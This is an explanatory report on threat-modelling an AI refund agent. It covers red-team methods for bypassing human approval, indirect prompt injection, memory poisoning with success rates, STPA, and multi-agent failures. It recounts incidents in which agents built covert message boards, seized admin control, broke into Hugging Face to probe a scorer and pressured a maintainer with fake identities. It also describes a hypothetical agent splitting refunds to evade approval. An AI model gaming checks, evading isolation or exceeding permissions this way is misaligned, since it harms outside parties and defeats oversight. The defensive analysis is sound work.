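| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside tool, add-on or prompt template brings in harmful instructions written in plain language, with no malicious code | A new version of a parcel-tracking tool describes any parcel more than two days late as lost |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the job change what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve, without taking it over completely | An email presents itself as service advice and defines a complaint as solved once the customer has been paid |
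| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra rights, and the coordinating agent believes it | Not applicable while the shop has one agent |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | An agent that works through a screen reads instructions that people overlook, such as tiny text or buttons outside the visible area | Applicable if the agent checks parcels on the courier's website |
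| Session context contamination | Material that enters early in a session biases later steps, and no single step looks wrong | A long, friendly opening message mentions several times that the shop never asks for returns |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocols that connect models to tools, for example by letting one tool server override another | The tracking service's description tells the model to disregard the order database |
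| Capability and architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its memory functions, the structure of its instructions or the rules that trigger human approval | A sender learns that claims up to €200 never reach a clerk |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools. Its entry overlaps with the one for supply chain compromise, since a poisoned tool description fits both.

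Of the additions, a team would most easily underrate disclosure. A chatbot that reveals its instructions mainly embarrasses its owner, but an attacker can use an agent's instructions to learn which tools exist and how to stay below the approval limit.

Microsoft recommends asking, for each category of failure, whether it can occur in the system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it. The answers can go directly into the columns of an FMEA table.

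### What the red team exploited

Microsoft's red team exploited bypass of human approval more consistently than any other failure, "at very high frequency". The team used three methods. It wore reviewers down with requests until they approved without reading. It exploited agents in which the model decides when to ask for approval, so that sometimes no request was made. It also divided a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Against the refund agent, these steps might be a new delivery address, a harmless note and a €190 refund, spread over one conversation. In several engagements, once someone had started the agent, the attack ran from an outside input to a serious result, such as data theft, without further human action.

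Three other patterns stood out:

- Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way in. The team observed it "at high frequency", often in combination with memory poisoning.
- Contaminated sessions and gradual escalation were highly effective. Detecting them requires analysis of the whole session, which most of the systems lacked.
- Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details about the system's design. Often the red team got these by simply asking the agent.

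All these frequencies are given in words. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the number of engagements, systems or attempts, so "very high frequency" could mean nearly every attempt or a little over half of them. The findings also describe what happens when skilled attackers try, while an occurrence score for the shop would also depend on how often anyone tries. The red team's experience is therefore a good reason to give approval bypass its own row, but it isn't enough to set that row's occurrence score.

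### Memory poisoning

According to Microsoft (2026), memory poisoning occurs when an outsider injects unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. MITRE ATLAS lists it as technique AML.T0080. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) cite a 60-day study in which Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies in 14 industries planting content in the memories of AI assistants.

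Memory lets an attacker delay an attack. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft (2026), a user opens a shared document with hidden instructions, and nothing happens. Days later, when the user has no reason to suspect the document, an unrelated message triggers the instructions. The assistant changes its memory, and the attacker starts to receive the user's schedule.

**The email assistant.** The 2025 white paper includes a test of an assistant much like the refund agent. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could answer an email, ignore it or notify its owner, and decided for itself what to remember. The first email contained an ordinary question about technical documentation and an instruction to remember a new procedure. After answering any email about the company's code, the assistant was to quietly forward the answer to an outside address.

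Bryan and colleagues then sent 30 harmless emails, 10 of which concerned code and needed an answer. The assistant forwarded 4 of those 10. It had not looked in its memory before replying to the other six. When the researchers changed its instructions so that it always checked, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%. With only ten emails, the first result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The explanation is more informative than the rate, because the attack failed only when the memory feature failed.

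The refund agent has no such gap, because prompt assembly always adds the notes to the context. The assistant also handled unrelated emails normally throughout the test, so checking for a general drop in quality would not have revealed the attack.

**MPBench.** Dash, Ge and colleagues (*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, 2026) tested the attack on a larger scale with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases in which an agent meets planted text while working with files, web pages, emails and similar material. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same language model. The average attack success rate was 50.46%, where success means only that the planted content reached the agent's memory. A second measurement checked whether the stored content influenced what the agent did in a new session.

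| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Planted content reached memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Stored content influenced a later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| Both, multiplied for each type of attack and averaged | about 5% | about 43% |

Only the last row matters for harm, and in that row the two agents differ by a factor of eight. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to design. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The refund agent resembles HERMES in this respect.

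An attack can succeed even if the planted text contains no command. In one type of attack, the text is a false fact that looks worth remembering, such as "Courier signatures for this building are unreliable." This worked on HERMES in 64.5% of cases and on OpenClaw in 8.3%. Another type imitates the record of a past success, such as a refund the shop supposedly granted despite a signature. Such sentences contain few of the signs that prompt-injection filters look for. The best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of the attacks with explicit commands or similar patterns but only 43% of those without.

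These rates come from a single model. In the email cases, the agent also received the planted text in a block labelled untrusted, whereas a real agent would have fetched it through a tool. Higher figures from other work need similar caution. MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries, reportedly inserted false records into memory more than 95% of the time. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* notes that a later paper on health-record agents describes the conditions of that test as idealised.

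**Mistaking a poisoned memory for a faulty model.** Ahad and colleagues argue that the usual response to misbehaviour makes memory poisoning hard to remove. In their example, a company's agents start including customer numbers in reports to the board, against the rules. The company blames the model and retrains it, but the problem returns in the next reporting period. The cause is a document in the agents' shared store that reads like a genuine compliance policy and calls for the customer numbers.

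To test this, Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods of tracing failures to 64 cases where they had planted the cause. One method attributed the failure to the model in all 64. They also offer a proof that an audit of the model alone can't distinguish the two causes, because a faulty model with a clean memory could have produced the same session logs.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The figure of 64 out of 64 comes from one of three methods. According to the summary, four safety filters detected nothing, but in the detailed results two of them flagged 20% and 30% of the final outputs. In 59 of 65 cases, the agents' written reasoning cited the planted document as the authority for including the numbers, which would have given an investigator who read it a strong clue. The proof applies to audits that examine the model but not the memory.

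The shop may record the wrong cause, because the payment record doesn't show what the model had read. If the shop blames the model and switches to another, the note stays in place and the new model will read it too. A direct comparison, which checks how the output changes when a suspected entry is removed, worked better for Ahad and colleagues. It found the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases and raised no false alarms. The shop could do the same with a stored copy of the context, though it would have to run each version several times because the model's output varies. If the agent pays in 14 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it, the note is almost certainly the cause.

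## Emergent risk: harm from interactions and from the agent's own choices

Failure-mode analysis focuses on parts that stop working, so it can miss emergent harm. The term covers both harm from interactions among parts that each work as designed and harm from model behaviour that nobody specified.

The shop's refund agent could show unspecified behaviour by splitting a large refund. The clerk takes two days to decide on large refunds, and the shop rates the agent on how fast it closes complaints. When the shop owes a customer €390, the agent pays it as two refunds of €195, neither of which needs the clerk's approval. Nobody attacked the agent, and it didn't mistake one order for another, but it met its target in a way its developers hadn't considered.

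### The goodwill loop

Interactions can do harm even when each agent's choices are unremarkable. Suppose the shop adds a loyalty agent, which reads the customer notes every night and can grant store credit. (The entries that the team marked "not applicable while the shop has one agent" now need another look.)

1. A parcel arrives two days late. The refund agent apologises and saves the note "deserves goodwill".
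2. The loyalty agent reads the note and grants €10, as its policy allows. It records "credit for delivery problem".
3. A month later, the same customer reports that an €80 lamp never came. The courier's record is unclear. The refund agent finds the credit, takes it as proof that the claim is valid, and pays.
4. The refund agent notes the payment, and the loyalty agent grants a larger credit.

The problem arises because the two agents turn one late parcel into several records, each of which looks like separate evidence. Every record is true, whereas ATFAA's belief loop starts from a false note.

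A simple model shows how fast such a loop can grow. Suppose each undeserved refund leads, through the notes and credits, to $r$ more on average. If $r$ is below 1, a single undeserved refund produces this many in total:

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

That is 2 refunds when $r$ is 0.5 and 10 when $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, the expected total grows without limit unless something outside the loop stops it, such as a limit on total loss. Testing either agent alone can't reveal $r$, because $r$ depends on how each agent reacts to the other's records.

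In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) list the conditions for studying a system part by part. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as in the whole, there must be no feedback loops, and analysts must be able to examine the interactions in pairs. The goodwill loop violates at least the condition about feedback.

Their handbook describes accidents in which nothing broke. In one, a car rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The devices worked as intended, but they disabled cars parked on a ferry because the ferry moved them with their engines off. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. *STPA Primer* calls these component interaction accidents, as opposed to component failure accidents.

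### STPA: working back from losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a four-stage hazard analysis that covers both kinds of accident. The analyst first identifies what must not happen, then works out which commands could cause it.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders can't accept, such as "the shop pays money it doesn't owe". A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. For the shop, one hazard is that it can issue a refund based solely on evidence written by its own agents. The worst-case condition is a customer asking for a refund. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that no refund may rest solely on the agents' own records.

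The team draws the **control structure**, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an agent. The refund agent sends commands to the refund tool and receives feedback on whether the payment went through. It receives no feedback on whether the claim was genuine, and a data-flow diagram wouldn't show that this feedback is missing.

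**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways. The table shows these four ways for the "issue refund" command.

| The command is... | In the shop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| not given when needed | The courier confirms that a parcel is lost, but the agent doesn't pay | An honest customer loses money |
| given when it does harm | The agent pays for the lamp because of the goodwill credit | The shop pays money that it doesn't owe |
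| given too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked a returned jacket | The shop pays for a jacket that comes back damaged |
| stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent refunds €20 for each week of a delay, and the payments go on after delivery | The shop pays money that it doesn't owe |

The last row applies only to actions that take time, so it would be empty for a single payment. The first row includes the rejection of a valid claim, which was missing from the team's STRIDE table. At this stage, the team doesn't ask why the agent would do any of these things or whether a safeguard exists.

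**Causal scenarios.** The team then asks why an unsafe control action might occur. It usually starts with the controller's process model, which is its internal picture of the thing it controls, because *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* says that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and their sensors sent a false touchdown signal. The software then treated the spacecraft as landed and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers had expected the false signals, but the software's requirements didn't include them.

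Like that touchdown signal, the goodwill credit is a real record, but it doesn't mean what the refund agent infers from it. The team can therefore look for ways to fix the record, such as storing the reason with each credit, as well as trying to make the model more careful.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, and readers can't check the claim from the handbook because it deliberately leaves out most references. The ferry case is enough to support the more modest claim that looking at commands and feedback reveals causes that a list of broken parts omits.

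### STPA on frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for internal research. The loss to prevent is theft of the company's intellectual property. Other models and a human auditor monitor the agent, and staff can shut it down. Mylius lists 18 hazards, focuses on one, and traces four unsafe control actions to possible causes.

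The causes varied widely. In one scenario, an ordinary bug stops the reset command from erasing all of the agent's memory, and nothing checks that the memory is gone. In another, the cause is human, because the agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is harmless. This requires both a persuadable auditor and a channel through which the agent's text reaches the auditor, and an analyst who looked at only one of these might see no problem. In a third, the cause is organisational, because staff detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown under pressure to finish the research.

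Other researchers had already sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for the same scenario. Mylius found several factors that would strengthen it. The comparison is weak because the sketch was not meant to be complete, and Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these factors. The exercise also covered a single invented company rather than a real system, and Mylius recommends a trial with a developer's own information.

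On the effort required, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Finding the same defects earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and one of the two people who reported it is a co-author of the handbook.

### What goes wrong between agents

STPA gives a team questions to ask but no data on which interactions tend to fail. The most widely used source for that is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes. They fall into three categories:

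- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys its task description.
- **Misalignment between agents:** one agent ignores what another has told it, or guesses when it should ask.
- **Verification:** the agents stop too early, or check the result badly.

A language model did most of the labelling. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that its labels matched those of human experts with 94% accuracy and a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

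$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the 94% is the observed agreement, $p_e$ is about 74%. Chance agreement can be that high when most failure modes are absent from most traces, since two careless annotators would both mostly answer "no". A kappa of 0.77 is still good, and it is a more informative measure of the labels than the 94%.

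Labels also can't show that the labelled behaviour caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs of agents that investigate technical faults. With one model, 71% of the successful runs contained repeated steps, which MAST counts as a failure mode, compared with 59% of the failed runs. Labelling only failed runs, as *Ask Your Advisor* did and a team investigating complaints would, can't reveal such a pattern.

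*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the failure closest to the goodwill loop. In one case study, several agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the last one gave a confident answer. In another case, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority view disappeared, so adding a reviewer can remove a right answer as well as a wrong one.

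Such failures may go unnoticed at the time. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite unrelated to Huang's framework of the same name, found that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without an error signal. The shop's logs would likewise show two agents completing their work every night. When several language models later judged the same *MAESTRO* failures, they sometimes disagreed about the cause.

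Agents with different owners create further problems. MAST's traces come from systems whose agents share a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep private information and answer to different people, and found some failures with no counterpart in MAST. For example, an agent may never discover that another one could have helped. The same act can also serve one owner and fail the other. If the courier's agent didn't disclose that a driver had lost a parcel, it might be doing what the courier wants while the shop turns down a valid claim.

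*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" because how the agents are organised also matters. They made that prediction in 2025, and models have become much stronger since. The goodwill loop supports the prediction to some extent, since a more capable refund agent would still lack the reason for the credit. But MAST covers agents that fail at their task because they coordinate badly, so it is of little help with agents that work together effectively towards something their owner never wanted.

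### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, during tests of how well its models can hack. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they shared an internal service for installing software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, gives this sequence:

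- **May:** Agents in training began to leave notes for each other in the shared service, and the notes grew into an improvised message board.
- **27 June:** A monitoring alert led staff to a test run that was using such a board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- **5 and 6 July:** After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It blocked the routes they had used, and testing resumed on 7 July.
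- **8 July:** Agents found a new way to exchange notes and also reached the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

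**How many agents took part.** Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

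*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of the agents, which called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

Many of the test's tasks were impossible, which helped set off the behaviour. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board. Training contributed too. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents improvised their own channels when that tool was off, and training then reinforced the habit.

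OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, but to METR, the attack itself seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. By then, the agents had a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check. In STPA's terms, hundreds of agents acted on a wrong process model when they attacked another company to get around this check.

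METR's explanation fits the order of events better, since the agents no longer lacked answers, but it still calls for some caution. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Different agents may also have joined for different reasons. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and joined because it might help the group.

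**What a threat model of single agents would have left out.** A team that drew one agent and its permissions would have seen an arrow to the software service and judged it necessary, which it was. It would probably have overlooked the following:

- The service connected every agent to every other one, although no diagram of a single agent has such an arrow.
- Discoveries added up. Once one agent had found working passwords or keys for Hugging Face accounts, all the others on the board could use them.
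- Work outlasted the agent that began it. The agent that started the main board handed its findings to another with the same task and a much larger budget, which then gave out hundreds of assignments.
- Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the rest. An analyst who assumes that each agent only pursues its own score would rule this out.

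METR believes the group reached milestones that even long-running single agents probably couldn't have reached, but says it's hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

### Should the agent be on the list of threat actors?

The threat model already lists the refund agent as a target and as a confused deputy. After July 2026, a team might also list it as an attacker, alongside the dishonest customer and the outsider.

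The best reason to do so is that an agent can adapt to a control, whereas a cracked bearing can't look for a way past the part an engineer adds. OpenAI blocked the agents' routes on 5 and 6 July, and within two days of the restart other agents had found new ones. Misuse cases can represent this adaptation because they describe an actor with resources and a goal. An occurrence score in a failure-mode table can't, because it is based on the assumption that the failure stays the same after someone adds a control.

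There are also reasons for restraint. The agents in the incident ran with safeguards off, on tasks that rewarded breaking into software, and some had budgets for days of work. The refund agent has five tools and a few minutes per email. OpenAI reports that in a new test, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This result is preliminary and comes from the company's own test, but a reduction is plausible. Calling the agent an "actor" may also lead a team to argue about what it wants, which nobody can settle in a design meeting.

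A team can avoid that argument by defining the agent's goal as whatever the shop measures and rewards. The split refund then fits into the usual six fields:

- **Actor:** the refund agent, with all its tools and credentials
- **Goal:** closed complaints, because the shop rates it on them
- **Preconditions:** the €200 limit applies to each payment; the clerk is slow; an open complaint lowers the rating
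- **Steps:** the agent splits the €390 into two payments and closes the complaint on the same day
- **Harm:** large refunds go out without a person's decision
- **Requirement:** the shop must not pay out more than €200 on one order without the clerk

This case does not depend on whether the agent has intentions. The requirement was already on the shop's never-do list, but the preconditions add new information, because a team that had only thought about dishonest customers would have had no reason to examine how the shop rates its own agent. Adding the agent as a sixth actor takes little work, since it raises the number of pairs to consider from 25 to 30. With two agents, it makes sense to add one more actor for the pair, since neither agent creates the goodwill loop alone.

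### Listing losses instead of behaviours

A sceptic could object that this analysis comes too late, because if emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody foresaw, no list of threats can include it. Nobody had written "agents build a message board out of a software service" in a threat model, and the next surprise will be something else.

Measurements support part of the objection. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 broad types and 26 specific ones, and checked how many of these a smaller sample would have revealed.

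| Failed runs examined | Broad types found | Specific types found |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | all | 81% |
| 200 | all | 92% |
| 500 | all | 95% |
| 2,000 | all | 99% |

So a small shop could learn the broad pattern from 50 failures but would miss about five of the specific types. The table also overstates coverage, because "all" means only the types found in these 3,211 runs and excludes any that would first appear in the next 3,000.

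A team can list unacceptable losses even when it can't list the behaviours that lead to them, which is also why the list of misuse cases could stay short. A check in the refund tool applies whether the cause is a planted line, a goodwill loop or a shortcut that nobody has imagined. Leveson and Thomas go further and claim that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, but it would be more accurate to say that it reduces the harm that some of them can cause.

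The July incident supports this reply only in part. OpenAI had listed the relevant danger, since its network controls existed to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic. But it wrongly assumed that agents with access only to a software service could not reach the outside or each other. Listing losses doesn't test such assumptions, so a team still has to work through the causal scenarios, which takes imagination.

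Reviewers can, however, imagine hazards fairly close to what happened. Ten months before the incident, Mylius's list of hazards included an agent that sets up unauthorised communication channels. In one of his scenarios, an agent stored information in ordinary files so that it would survive a memory reset. In another, staff delayed a shutdown after a warning. None of these matches the incident exactly. The file scenario concerned one agent's memory, and the staff in the other scenario hesitated under commercial pressure, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff judged that the run didn't need to stop. But a reviewer who had asked "What else can these agents write to, and who reads it?" would have identified the software service.

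As with misuse cases, the reply is weakest for outgoing email. The loyalty agent's notes could gradually lead the refund agent to promise customers more than the policy allows. Every payment could then stay within its limit while the shop made thousands of promises it couldn't keep.

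## Ranking threats when failures occur at a rate

The shop's list of threats is now too long to tackle all at once, so the team has to rank it. It is more useful to ask how often a failure occurs, over how many runs, and against how persistent an attacker, than to ask whether it can happen. Ranking usually starts with the second question for ordinary software, but for a language model the answer is almost always yes, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

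### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the team sends the refund agent 3,000 test emails and finds no wrong refund. The true failure rate, $p$, may still be above zero. If the emails are independent, the chance of a clean test is $(1-p)^{3000}$, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. For $n$ emails without a failure:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

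With no failures in 3,000 test emails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At 20,000 emails a day, that still allows 20 wrong refunds a day. If one test email had failed, the bound would be about 0.16%, or 32 wrong refunds a day. To show with the same confidence that the agent makes fewer than one wrong refund a day, the team would need about 60,000 tests without a failure. That is three days of the shop's email, and someone would have to check every result.

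The same calculation helps interpret headlines. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. This is a good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of independent cases, the true success rate for attacks could still be as high as 2.3%.

### Tests that share a cause or miss real conditions

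The bound of 0.1% is valid only if the test emails are independent and resemble real ones. Suppose the team wrote 30 emails and had software reword each 100 times. If the agent treats all versions of an email alike, the test contains only 30 independent cases. The bound then rises to 9.5%, or 1,900 wrong refunds a day.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate an effective sample size from the number of versions per email, $m$, and the correlation between their results, $\rho$:

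$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 100 versions and a modest correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the 3,000 emails give as much information as about 275 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1.1%, or 220 wrong refunds a day. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because that requires comparing failures.

Shared causes also bunch failures together once the agent is in use. An average of 20 wrong refunds a day could mean 20 every day, which a clerk could correct. It could also mean none for a year and then 7,300 within days, after the courier renames a delivery status.

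If a test is unrepresentative, the real failure rate can exceed the test's upper bound. Suppose every test email includes an order number, but 5% of real emails, or 1,000 a day, don't. If the agent picks the wrong order for 10% of those, it makes 100 wrong refunds a day, five times the supposed maximum. Testing more emails with order numbers would lower the bound without making it more accurate, so the team should test each condition separately.

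### Repeated attempts

The customer with the €140 jacket could simply write again after each refusal. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300.

Developers have begun to publish attack success rates by number of attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark from Anthropic's July 2026 system card, a report on a model's tests. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, as did 2.0% of attackers who had 15 attempts. At 15 attempts, the rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's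 *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

Published figures for older models cover more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives figures for up to 200 against Opus 4.6 operating software through a screen without extra safeguards. The table compares the published rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

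| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, on screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, probably because a benchmark averages over easy and hard targets. If half of all attempts succeed in two of 100 scenarios and none succeed in the other 98, the average success rate is 1%, but even after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in only two. For a fixed set of attacks with an average success rate of 1%, the result after 100 tries is therefore at most 63% and may be far lower.

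An attacker who learns from each failure can have a higher chance of success than the formula gives. If the success rate starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 43%, compared with 10% at a constant rate. An outsider can also look for weak scenarios by trying different customers, documents and order fields until something works, while the customer who wants to keep his jacket has only one order to argue about. The shop should treat the formula's result as a reasonable estimate for the customer but possibly too low for the outsider.

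Willison (2026) discusses a case similar to the refund agent, in which 6,000 attempts to manipulate an email-reading assistant on Opus 4.6 all failed. The upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05% per attempt. If the shop received 50 attack emails a day, that bound would allow one success every 40 days on average. But it applies only to the people who took part, and the next attacker may have a better idea. Willison accepts that the models have become much harder to attack, but still advises against any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

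### Why published attack rates are hard to compare

A model's failure rate can vary widely with the setting and the route of attack. Single on-screen attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, but VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. TechRepublic adds that these percentages apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

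Companies also measure different things, and those that test their models harder tend to publish worse results. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, which corresponds to a failure rate of 3.7%. Anthropic reported that attacks on one of its browser agents succeeded 31.5% of the time. VentureBeat warns against comparing the two figures, because OpenAI used known attacks in one setting, whereas Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model's behaviour across 129 environments.

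The figures can help the shop choose a model, but none of these settings is a refund desk, so the shop will have to measure its own agent's rate with its own tools and emails.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, contains one of the few real counts of agents acting against outsiders. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

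Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. For small counts like this, the Wilson interval is a good way to express the uncertainty. With an observed share $\hat p$, $n$ runs and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives a range from about 4.5% to 14.4%. The range accounts only for chance variation and assumes 122 independent runs of the same kind, but these runs were of different kinds and were not independent.

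AISI catalogued 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

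The overall 8.2% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular model, and would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent. The ten runs may therefore amount to far fewer independent events, and even the intervals in the table are too narrow.

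The test conditions make it even harder to apply the rate elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The incident is a reason for the shop to keep this threat on its list, but the shop can't use it to estimate the threat's likelihood.

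A rate from ordinary use looks very different. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Opus 5 found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). Part of the gap comes from the unit, because one run of an agent can contain hundreds of completions. If the refund agent needed five completions per email, it would produce 100,000 completions a day, and a rate of 0.01% would mean ten daily incidents. A threat model should always specify the unit for each rate.

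### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A pass-or-fail count wastes information. An email that the agent handled correctly once might still go wrong in one run out of 500. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden information to predict failures that are too rare for a normal test. They call the share of a query's possible outputs that show a certain behaviour its **elicitation probability**. Their method has four steps:

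1. Take a sample of queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability, either by running it many times or from the probabilities that the model computes.
2. Keep the ten highest values.
3. Convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

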